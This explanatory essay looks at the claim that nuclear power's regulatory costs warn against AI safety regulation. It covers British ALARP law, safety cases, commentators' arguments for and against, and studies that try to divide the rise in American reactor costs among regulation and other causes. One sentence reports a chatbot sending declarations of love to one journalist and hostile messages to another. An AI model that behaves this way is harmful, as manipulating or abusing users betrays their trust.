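# Nuclear Power's Regulatory Costs as a Warning for AI Safety Regulation

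## How nuclear regulators decide that a reactor is safe enough

People debating how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to nuclear power. Some commentators argue that safety regulation made reactors too expensive to build in much of the West and warn that it could do the same to AI. The warning rests on the assumption that nuclear regulators keep asking for more safety and have no clear place to stop. Testing that assumption requires a few legal and engineering concepts, mostly from British law.

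### Goals and rulebooks

In Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an independent statutory body, licenses nuclear sites, inspects them and can shut down operations that pose an unacceptable risk. Its American counterpart is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. British safety law makes whoever creates a risk responsible for managing it. The responsible organisation is usually called the duty holder, and at a power station it is normally the company with the site licence.

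British regulators set a safety objective and let the operator choose how to meet it, while the United States and France require a specific method, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Interim Report* (2025). The British government appointed the taskforce in 2025 to speed up the approval of new reactors.

A station can lose its connection to the grid, and with it the power for its cooling pumps. A rulebook might require two diesel generators of a stated capacity in separate buildings, which an inspector could check. If the regulator sets a goal instead, the operator has to show that the reactor core will stay cool without the grid, whether through generators, batteries, or a design in which water circulates without pumps. With a rulebook, the operator knows when it has done enough, but the rules fit badly with designs that the regulator never imagined. A goal fits any design,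 but the operator has to work out how much proof will satisfy the regulator. British sites are subject to both kinds of rule, since the legal limits on radiation dose are fixed numbers, whatever the operator argues.

### What a safety case contains

In British nuclear regulation, an operator uses a safety case to show that it has met a goal. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide that its inspectors have used since June 2026, defines one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a similar definition used by engineers in other safety-critical industries, which ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case therefore concerns a particular reactor on a particular site. If the same design is built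 on a coast with a different flood risk, part of the argument has to change.

ONR expects the duty holder to connect claims to evidence through arguments. A claim is an assertion that the duty holder can show to be true. ONR's example is that the fuel will stay intact and keep fission products from escaping, both when the plant is running normally and during the faults that designers anticipate. (Fission products are the radioactive fragments left when uranium atoms split.) An argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to facts. For the fuel, the argument might be that the metal tubes around the uranium stay below the temperature at which they would burst, even after a coolant pump fails. The evidence would include calculations of that temperature, experiments that check the computer code behind the calculations, and records from similar reactors already running. Important claims often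 rest on several arguments and kinds of evidence, so that one bad calculation need not invalidate the whole case.

A safety case consists of many documents. An overall report usually sits at the top and summarises the main hazards, the systems that control them and the remaining risk. More detailed reports on design, operation and maintenance come below it, followed by test results and training records. The safety case also contains instructions, including the limits within which staff must run the plant, the maintenance schedule and the emergency plan. ONR also wants the duty holder to point out weaknesses in its own case and to allow for uncertainty without compounding pessimistic assumptions.

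The duty holder writes and owns the safety case, as ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) notes in announcing the new guide. ONR's inspectors judge whether the case is adequate, using a set of Safety Assessment Principles. They examine samples, chosen according to the risk, and may not insist on a particular format or notation. ONR wrote the principles for inspectors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that developers also use them as guidance when they build their arguments.

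ONR enforces these judgements through the site licence. It attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence, and several of them require safety cases, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) explains. At the design stage, a safety case consists largely of intentions and principles, but by the time the reactor runs it needs full arguments and evidence. ONR expects an adequate case for each stage before the project moves on to it. The duty holder then reviews the whole case, typically every ten years, and compares the plant with current standards as well as those in force when it was built. A reactor vendor can also request a design assessment before anyone has chosen a site. This process is voluntary and can take up to four years.

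### ALARP and gross disproportion

A nuclear safety case has to show, among other things, that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses a slightly different phrase, "so far as is reasonably practicable", and imposes the duty on every employer in Great Britain, nuclear or not. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* treats the two phrases as similar in meaning. That meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner died in the collapse of an underground roadway.

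The court held that the owner of the mine had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to remove it. The greater the risk, the less the sacrifice counts, according to a passage reproduced in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators. The owner may leave a measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must also weigh the two in advance, "at a point of time anterior to the accident", a phrase from the judgment that Bampton (2025) repeats in a talk on ALARP.

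Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any measure that costs more than it is worth. Because of the word "grossly", under ALARP the duty holder must adopt some of these measures and may stop only where the cost far exceeds the benefit. ONR disregards whether the duty holder can afford a measure, but it counts profit lost while a station stands idle for the work as part of the cost.

Most ALARP decisions involve no such calculation. ONR's inspectors ask what more the duty holder could do to reduce the risk, and why it should not do so. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, tells its new staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* that they can decide the great majority of cases by referring to good practice that regulators and industry already agree on. ONR does not normally ask for the best practice found anywhere, and a duty holder may depart from agreed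 good practice if its own method reduces the risk as far as the law requires.

Good practice is only a starting point for a novel design, so the duty holder has to argue the case in more detail, sometimes with a cost-benefit analysis. Such an analysis can support the argument, but ONR will not accept it on its own.

British practice also divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The numerical boundaries between them help ONR decide where to direct its attention. The ALARP duty applies in all three, but ONR will not usually press for further improvement once a risk is broadly acceptable.

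### The test in numbers

Suppose that a new safety system for a reactor would cost £5 million. It would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people, and the station has 40 years left to run. The expected number of deaths averted is

1/10,000 × 100 × 40 = 0.4.

At £2 million for each prevented death, the benefit is £0.8 million, so the system costs 6.25 times its benefit. The duty holder must install it unless that ratio is high enough to count as gross disproportion. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, states that the duty holder may reject a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor".

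The factors in current guidance go back to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, the last reactor Britain completed. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and around 10 where it is higher. ONR repeated these figures in the October 2025 edition of its ALARP guide.

| Disproportion factor | Where it applies | Most the duty holder must spend | Is the £5 million system required? |
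|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | £0.8 million | No |
| 2 | Low risks to the public | £1.6 million | No |
| 3 | Risks to workers (upper figure) | £2.4 million | No |
| 10 | Higher risks to the public | £8 million | Yes |

So whether the same system is compulsory depends on who would die and on whether the regulator regards a 1 in 10,000 chance as high. Locke's numbers are rules of thumb. HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and its inspectors judge each case separately.

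The £2 million value for a prevented death is also an assumed round figure. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis does not set a fixed value, and its method raises the value each year in line with income per head. At any value between £1.25 million and about £4.2 million, the system would still be required with a factor of 10 but not with a factor of 3.

HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, which over 40 years reduces the £0.8 million to roughly £0.6 million. The system would still be required at a factor of 10, but no longer at a factor of 8. However, ONR usually also counts the cost of clean-up and other economic damage when an accident would reach beyond the site. If this accident also caused £1 billion of such damage, the system would avert another £4 million of expected loss before discounting. That would raise the benefit to £4.8 million, and the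 system would be required even at a factor of 2. The estimated cost of a reactor accident can therefore matter more than the choice of factor.

### A test that may change

British lawyers disagree about whether the test should include the word "grossly". In 2011, in *Quantum v Baker*, a judge in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute. The Taskforce thought that ALARP encouraged excessive caution in practice, and its final report of November 2025 recommended that the legal test be only whether a measure is proportionate, given the level of risk. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, recounts the judge's remark and welcomes the recommendation, which is substantively the same as a test Nail's law firm had proposed. The recommended change would presumably lower the disproportion factor towards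 1.

The UK government responded more cautiously. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation after consulting on how to keep the existing level of protection for workers and the public. It aimed to finalise any change before the end of 2026. The deadline for the wider programme of nuclear reforms is the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), published in September.

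### ALARA

A related principle, "as low as reasonably achievable" or ALARA, governs exposure to radiation. Operators must keep doses within legal limits and then reduce them as far as is reasonable, given social, economic and environmental factors. American regulators have long applied ALARA to radiation doses. In Britain, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, ALARA is part of environmental protection, and operators satisfy it by using the "best available techniques". The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles include a broader version, which calls for "the highest level of safety that can reasonably be achieved".

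ALARA and ALARP both require an operator to keep reducing something until further reduction stops being reasonable. ALARA applies to radiation doses, including the small ones people receive during normal operation, while ALARP applies to any foreseeable risk of harm, from a core meltdown to a fall from scaffolding. Under ALARP, the rule from *Edwards* also lets an operator refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. ALARA's wording lists economic and social factors among the things to consider but doesn't specify how heavily each should weigh against a lower dose.

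## The warning from nuclear power and who gives it

Some critics of nuclear regulators think this vagueness did great damage. If no one has defined what counts as reasonable, a regulator can require more safety whenever reactors get cheaper, which cancels the saving. In February 2023, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied a similar complaint to AI.

### Aaronson on the anti-nuclear movement

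Aaronson was then working at OpenAI, partly on a way to detect text written by its models. Microsoft had just released a chatbot built on those models, which produced declarations of love for one journalist and hostile messages to another. Some people told Aaronson that companies should stop developing such systems, or keep them from the public, until critics agreed that they were safe. Aaronson disagreed in *Should GPT exist?* and gave nuclear power as an example that he thought about constantly.

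He wrote that the activists who fought reactors in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his account, they burdened the industry with bureaucracy and kept driving up its costs, on the principle that a reactor cheap enough to compete was not yet safe enough. He argued that countries burned more coal, oil and gas instead, so the activists helped cause climate change.

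Aaronson gave no figures for reactor costs or the extra fuel. His main lesson was about certainty, and he allowed for "another twist" in which global warming prevents an ice age, so the activists turn out to have saved civilisation. For the same reason, he declined to endorse anyone's detailed forecast about AI, whether hopeful or gloomy. He was arguing against shutting down language models and didn't discuss licences, safety cases or any other particular rule.

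Aaronson asked whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until chatbots caused at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. That standard counts only harm that has already happened. He proposed a separate limit for the largest possible harm. His "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he said his own might be as high as 0.02. A reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the probability of catastrophe from AI below 0.3, in which case Aaronson's limit would rule out the gamble. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that a civilisation should refuse even a favourable bet if it would not survive losing.

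### Two accounts of how regulation goes wrong

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, gives a reason to expect the same mistake again. He argues that governments care most about the next election, military rivals and small, well-organised groups at home, and have little reason to care about a risk that falls mostly on foreigners and future generations.

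Tabarrok discusses nuclear technology in one paragraph of the essay. He writes that governments regulated it strictly but still raced each other to build the most dangerous weapons in history, while their crackdown on civilian use left a nuclear power industry that is "worse than stagnant". He expects governments to treat AI the same way, restricting companies while developing it themselves for war, policing and propaganda. Unlike Aaronson's story, Tabarrok's argument doesn't involve the cost of reactors.

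Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 American law that requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Environmentalists got the powers they asked for, but according to Tabarrok the law now has exemptions for oil, gas and highways and none for solar farms, wind farms or high-speed rail, so it slows the move away from fossil fuels. He thinks AI safety campaigners should expect little better, since many want governments to issue permits for AI models much as this law governs permits for construction.

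One reader of the essay pointed out that a government can leave AI companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so the military danger is no reason to oppose rules for companies. Another listed regulation that had worked, including the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol. To predict that AI rules will fail, Tabarrok would have to show that regulatory failures are more common than successes, or that they resemble AI more closely. Tabarrok answered that campaigners who spread fear of AI also lend support to bad rules they never asked for. That may be true, but it doesn't show how often regulation fails. The second reader's objection also applies to an argument that rests on nuclear power alone.

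Rohit Krishnan raises a similar worry, without mentioning nuclear power, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon. He was replying to another essay by Scott Alexander, which estimated that safety rules would add only 1–2% to the cost of training a model. Krishnan objects that the estimate leaves out indirect costs. Staff work more slowly when they must wait for evaluators and lawyers, and talented researchers may avoid companies with a lot of compliance work. He points to Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department but in his view slow the business by far more than 2.5%.

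The headcount doesn't establish this, because Krishnan doesn't measure the slowdown, and he concedes that the lawyers may prevent enough harm to justify it. His other concern is the regulatory ratchet, in which authorities add and tighten requirements but rarely remove them. He argues that a few sensible rules create an apparatus that then expands. His examples are financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the September 11 attacks, and the Food and Drug Administration.

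Krishnan still accepts some AI rules. He sees value in disclosing training data, protecting whistleblowers, and having experts try to make a model misbehave before its release. He thinks most current proposals would not yet turn the United States into an over-regulated backwater. Because rules are hard to remove, he wants legislators to choose them carefully and say exactly what each one is for.

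### Officials and investors since 2025

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, later repeated the warning in an April 2025 speech to technology founders and researchers. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, Kratsios (2025) recalled that at the end of 1972 the United States had 30 nuclear plants in operation, 55 under construction and more than 80 planned or on order. Over the past 30 years, he said, it had built three commercial reactors and closed ten. He blamed the well-intentioned regulation of the 1970s, which he said had become "an ever-tightening ratchet".

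Kratsios did not estimate how much of the decline was due to regulation, and he mentioned no other cause. He listed AI among the technologies the administration wanted to promote and asked for a "common-sense, pro-innovation regulatory regime" for them, but he named no AI rule that would repeat the error.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, links the rejection of nuclear power to a broader slowdown in American productivity growth. In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), a February interview, he says productivity grew about three times as fast between 1880 and 1930 as it has since 1971, and about twice as fast between 1930 and 1970. He attributes the slowdown mainly to the spread of regulation. "We decided we didn't want nuclear power", he says, adding that the country also decided against a space program and faster cars. He describes chips and software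 as the exception, saying they advanced quickly.

The growth in regulation did coincide with the slowdown, as Andreessen says, but that doesn't show that regulation caused it. He expects the same kind of restraint to slow AI. He complains that the law does not allow an AI to practise as a doctor, but says he isn't proposing to scrap all the regulations. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has money at stake, and he also has some influence on policy. By June 2026 he sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an event notice from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

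Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared AI with nuclear power in the March 2026 issue of his company's newsletter, *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. He wrote that oil companies spent years spreading propaganda to make people fear nuclear power, that this fear held back construction, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution of other energy sources. He sees a similar campaign against AI and supports a federal law that would override state AI rules. Some of the campaigners may be AI companies. Blockchain.News' *Andrew Ng Warns of Anti-AI Messaging Tactics* (2026) reports that he suspects large firms of using talk of safety to obtain regulation that suits them.

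The claims are bolder in opinion journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition*, from mid-2026, repeats a newsletter's statement that regulation raised the cost of nuclear energy ninefold, without saying how anyone arrived at the number. The article is mainly about a proposed ban on new data centres, so its parallel concerns where companies may build and has little to do with whether AI models are safe. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* tells the story of "nuclear Doomers" as a thinly disguised attack on people who worry about AI. It calls the NRC "a de-facto ban on nuclear energy for 50 years", though the three reactors that Kratsios counted show that the ban was not literal.

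CNAS (2025), a publication of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, also opposes heavy regulation based on speculative fears, but its version of the warning starts from an accident. It reports that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It also cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide.

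An association like this can't separate the effects of the accident from those of the rules that followed it, or of other changes in the same years. But if fear after an accident did most of the damage to nuclear power, the lesson for AI is different, because a rule that prevented an early disaster could save the AI industry from a much worse reaction later.

### The argument in five premises

Most people who give the warning do so in a few sentences, and they leave several steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

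1. Regulation caused much of the rise in the cost of building reactors.
2. The safety gained was worth less than the energy lost.
3. The cause was a general mechanism, such as a regulatory ratchet or an open-ended duty to reduce risk, and not something peculiar to reactors or to the 1970s.
4. The safety regimes now proposed for AI share that mechanism.
5. AI is similar enough to nuclear power for the lesson to carry over.

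If all five premises are true, governments should expect safety regulation to make AI more expensive or less available and to provide too little safety in return. The following sections examine each premise.

The proponents support some of these steps much better than others. Aaronson asserts the first two. Kratsios and Andreessen support the third by treating reactors as one of many cases, including aircraft, railways and space travel. Krishnan and Tabarrok come closest to arguing that AI rules would work through the same mechanism, but they rely mostly on other industries. Hardly anyone defends the last step. Aaronson spends more time on how a chatbot differs from a nuclear weapon than on how it resembles a reactor.

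An argument with this many steps can be weaker than it sounds. Suppose someone thinks that each premise has an 80% chance of being true, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all five are true is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. In reality the premises are not independent. Evidence that a ratchet raised the cost of reactors would support both the first and the third, for example, which would make the whole argument more likely than this figure suggests.

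The strength of the conclusion also depends on how far the premises are true. The warning would be weaker if regulation caused a fifth of the rise in costs than if it caused most of the rise. Krishnan's advice to choose rules carefully requires only a modest risk that rules will accumulate, while a case against any safety regulation of AI would need all five premises in a strong form. Even if the argument fails, AI regulation might still be too expensive for reasons unrelated to reactors.

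### The opposite lesson

Others draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power and want AI to be regulated more like it. In October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI called for governments to regulate AI like nuclear power plants. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports the view that releases of the most capable models need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". On this view, the slowness that Kratsios and Andreessen deplore helps keep people safe. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also recommends learning from the nuclear industry. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has even used the stagnation of nuclear power as a hopeful precedent, because it suggests that societies can hold back one technology while others advance.

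There is also a commercial case for nuclear-style regulation. The National Interest (2025), an American foreign policy magazine, praises the 1954 revision of the Atomic Energy Act, which opened the way for private nuclear power in the United States. The article credits the law's framework with helping American companies innovate and lead, and recommends a similarly "centralized, clear regulatory environment" for AI. Kratsios's complaint is about the rules of the 1970s, so both accounts could be right. A clear framework might have helped the industry start, and later rules might have made nuclear power too expensive. That would count against the idea that nuclear regulation as such did the harm.

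Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, took up the comparison because AI companies had used it first. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an essay for TIME, Khlaaf (2023) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had asked for a federal agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. Operators of nuclear sites need a licence too, but they must also follow safety rules and, in Britain, meet the ALARP duty. Altman had also described the European Union's planned AI Act as over-regulation and said that OpenAI would stop operating there if it could not comply. Khlaaf saw a conflict between saying that future AI needed a nuclear-style regime and suggesting that present AI hardly needed rules. Khlaaf concludes that companies that invoke nuclear danger must "take the analogy to completion".

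Small failures can combine into a catastrophe, so regulators examine every part of a nuclear plant, including the uranium, software and concrete. Khlaaf gives the example of the 2003 blackout across the north-eastern United States, to which a minor software bug contributed. If companies can't yet control lesser harms from AI, such as discrimination and help with cyberattacks, they have no sound basis for claiming they could control greater ones. Khlaaf therefore wants regulators to apply existing nuclear methods to the software, hardware and data of AI systems in high-risk uses, without waiting for more powerful models.

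The essay doesn't cover what these methods would cost. It does reject one part of the nuclear model, general licensing, because AI systems consist of ordinary software and hardware. A general licence for AI would therefore be hard to confine and could reserve basic tools for a privileged few. Ng similarly fears rules that large companies favour, although he and Khlaaf disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Khlaaf also sees no scientific basis for forecasts that AI will cause human extinction, and regards talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms. The case for nuclear-style practice therefore doesn't depend on believing the worst predictions about AI.

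By 2025 Khlaaf was also defending nuclear regulation against the AI industry. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which Khlaaf wrote with Guerra, argues that the rush to supply electricity for AI has become a reason to weaken nuclear safety rules, and it responds to critics of ALARA. AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* makes clear that both Khlaaf and Guerra support nuclear energy. In it, Guerra says of nuclear power that "it's safe because we make it safe", through long licensing reviews and close study of past failures. If strict rules helped produce the good record of modern reactors, that record can't show the rules were unnecessary, which matters when judging whether the safety gained was worth the energy lost.

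### The academic literature

Scholars have mostly borrowed from nuclear power much as Khlaaf does. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, most of them about weapons and diplomacy. It sorts the works into four groups: the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

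The domestic group is the newest, and the one that deals with nuclear power stations. Its writers draw on the NRC and regulators of other dangerous industries for ways to manage risk, organise inspections, assign liability and learn from accidents. Wasil and colleagues recommend "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that they keep certain risks below preset limits. Others want a single outside body to oversee developers, or a duty to report incidents. The group acknowledges that AI models are hard to inspect and that their safety goals may be ambiguous, so most of its writers propose adapting nuclear methods instead of copying them. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks.

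Hatz's review describes several failures from nuclear history that scholars treat as warnings, such as the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. The review does not mention rising costs, and the failures it describes do not include the expense of licensing reactors or the number of reactors that utilities never built.

This may partly reflect how Hatz searched. The review's listed search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation", but none concern construction costs or power station licensing. Hatz looked for journal articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, while the warning about cost circulates mainly in blogs, speeches and interviews. Even so, the authors who recommend nuclear safety methods for AI had good reason to consider what those methods cost the nuclear industry, and Hatz never mentions the subject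 when describing their work.

Hatz also argues that comparing very different technologies can be useful, for instance by showing which policies would not work for AI. That is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it gives less support to the warning about cost. Anyone who predicts that AI rules will become as expensive as reactor rules has to show that the same causes apply to both.

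## How much of the rise in reactor costs came from regulation

Critics and supporters of nuclear power disagree about why American reactors became far more expensive to build between the late 1960s and the 1980s. The warning about AI holds only if regulation caused much of the rise, and economists and engineers have tried to measure regulation's share in several ways.

### American reactor costs since the 1960s

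Most studies compare overnight costs, which are what plants would cost if builders finished them in a single night and so paid no interest during construction. To compare plants of different ages and sizes, researchers adjust each plant's overnight cost for inflation and divide it by the plant's electrical capacity in kilowatts.

Overnight costs leave out interest, which makes a large difference. Suppose a builder borrows $5 billion, the overnight cost of a plant, at 8% a year and spends it evenly over construction. The total with interest is about $6.4 billion if construction takes six years and about $8.2 billion if it takes twelve. A rule that only causes delay therefore hardly shows up in overnight costs.

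The US government's energy statistics agency studied 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, from 1986, gives these averages, with overnight costs in 1982 dollars per kilowatt:

| Construction began | Reactors | Utility's estimate at the start | Final overnight cost | Months to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
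| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 112 |

The overnight cost nearly quadrupled in eight years. With financing charges included, the cost rose from about $700 to about $3,100 per kilowatt, and three-quarters of that increase came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment. The sample excludes reactors due to open after 1986, so it omits some of the slowest and most expensive projects.

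After the 1970s the United States began almost no reactors until Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024. The policy scholar Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts their overnight cost at about $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars. Adjusted for consumer prices, that is roughly $3,400 in 1982 dollars, which is about 45% more than the reactors of 1974–75 cost and more than five times the cost of those of 1966–67. The total cost of Vogtle 3 and 4 was about $35 billion, or about $15,700 per kilowatt.

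Some sources give larger multiples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. The Washington Examiner attributed a ninefold increase to regulation. Heninger also blames the NRC's rules, but his figure includes cost increases from all causes.

### Rules that changed during construction

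Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, gathered much of the early evidence about regulation. He spoke at anti-nuclear rallies in the 1970s and now supports building more reactors, as he recounts in *Nuclear Power* (2026), an overview of his own work. His 1981 book, *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, analysed the construction costs of 46 reactors and compared them with those of coal plants. He counted 21 official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The new requirements often applied to reactors already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work.

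The number of rules grew, but counting them doesn't measure their cost, since one guide might require an expensive second cooling system and another might only describe what every builder already did. Komanoff's later article, *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, attributed a sixfold growth in real costs to new reactors' "greater complexity, scope, and regulatory surveillance". Regulators demanded some of that complexity, but engineers chose some of it when they designed larger plants.

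The Energy Information Administration tried to measure the effect of regulation statistically. The number of rules and the industry's experience both rose steadily over time, so no method could separate their effects. The agency used the date construction began as a stand-in for the rules in force. With other factors held constant, costs rose by about 9% for each year later that construction began. Costs also rose by 1.2% for each 1% increase in construction time.

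A rise of 9% a year doubles the cost of the reactors in the table between 1966–67 and 1974–75. Construction time grew by 45%, which multiplies costs by another 1.56. Together the two effects account for a factor of about 3.1, out of a total of 3.8.

Not all of that can be attributed to regulation. The start date reflects every gradual change in the industry, including growing experience. Experience should have lowered costs, so it may hide part of the effect of regulation. New rules lengthened construction, but so did poor scheduling, idle workers and low morale. The agency concluded that its data could not separate the costs of regulatory changes from those of bad management. It did find that utilities that managed construction themselves built reactors for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, although they all had the same regulator.

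The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island provides another way to estimate the effect of regulation, because the NRC imposed many new requirements on unfinished reactors afterwards. Pielke cites a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors completed before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. If the new requirements caused the whole difference in cost, they would account for about 64% of the later reactors' cost.

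That estimate is probably too high. Costs were already rising quickly before 1979, so the later reactors would have been more expensive even without an accident. Troubled projects were also more likely to be unfinished in 1979 than well-run projects begun in the same year, which makes the later group look more expensive for reasons unrelated to new rules. The effect also varied between reactors. St Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction during the accident, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while the most expensive reactors of the period cost nearly $11,000.

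The case against rules that change during construction is stronger than the case against strict rules in general, because a builder who knows the requirements in advance can design for them once. In 1971, a federal court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced the government to revise its rules, which affected 88 reactors that were seeking permits, under construction or awaiting a licence.

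### Dividing the increase among its causes

The US Department of Energy kept a database of detailed engineering estimates of what each part of a typical plant cost. In 1987 it compared a reactor of median cost with the best-run projects of the time. Labour cost about $1,520 per kilowatt at the median plant, $660 at the best ones and $520 at a coal plant. The median plant spent almost five times as much as the best ones on supervising work at the site.

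The physicist Bernard Cohen, a prominent defender of nuclear power, used these figures in 1990 and attributed the labour problems to "regulatory turbulence". Constant rule changes could leave crews waiting for new drawings. But the best-run projects dealt with the NRC in the same period and spent only about a quarter more on labour than a coal plant. Unless those projects escaped most of the changes, their managers must have coped with them much better than others did.

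Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, used a model to divide the gap between the same two types of plant among the parties responsible. The median plant had an overnight cost of $2.53 billion in 1987 dollars, compared with $1.46 billion for the well-run one, and took 98 months to build instead of 72. Including interest, the gap was $1.31 billion. The model attributes it as follows:

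| Party | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management team | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

Forsyth and colleagues estimated part of the regulator's share by subtraction. They assumed a level of competence for the designers and subcontractors, calculated how much repeated work that would explain, and attributed the rest to designs left incomplete because of the regulator. When they assumed less skilled subcontractors, the subcontractors' share of the cost rose from 26.1% to 38.2%. The comparison also omits any cost that regulation added to both plants. If new rules had added $500 million to each, the gap between them would be the same. The 22% figure therefore measures regulation's share of the difference in cost between reactors in 1987, and its share of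 the rise since the 1960s may have been larger.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compares the Department of Energy's 1976 and 1987 cost estimates for one standard Westinghouse design and splits the increase among 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. The physical parts of the plant and the labour to install them accounted for the rest.

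Pielke presents the 72% as evidence of the effect of changing regulation, and regulation surely caused some of it. The database's compilers blamed the growing number of safety rules and the owners' reactions to them, along with repeated work, constant redesign and low morale. But a badly organised site also needs more supervisors and planners, whatever the rules require. The 72% is a measure of which budgets grew, and it doesn't separate regulation from the other causes.

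Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. The cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site, about 30% to research and development, mainly design changes, and about 40% to declining worker performance for reasons other than direct safety requirements.

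The 30% for safety covers only the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so it is not regulation's share of the cost of a whole reactor. It also omits safety measures that the researchers counted as research and development, such as the much thicker steel shell that Westinghouse adopted so that air could cool the reactor without pumps in an emergency. Adding the whole research category would bring the figure to about 60%, but that would overstate the share for safety, since the designers also wanted a simpler building that was easier to construct.

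Falling productivity is part of all these accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers on containment buildings installed per hour fell by about 40%, and the amount of concrete by about 50%. Productivity fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in American construction generally, and the steepest drop followed Three Mile Island, which suggests that regulation was a cause. But Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews indicating that workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. Safety rules can make such problems worse, but better planning could have prevented many of them.

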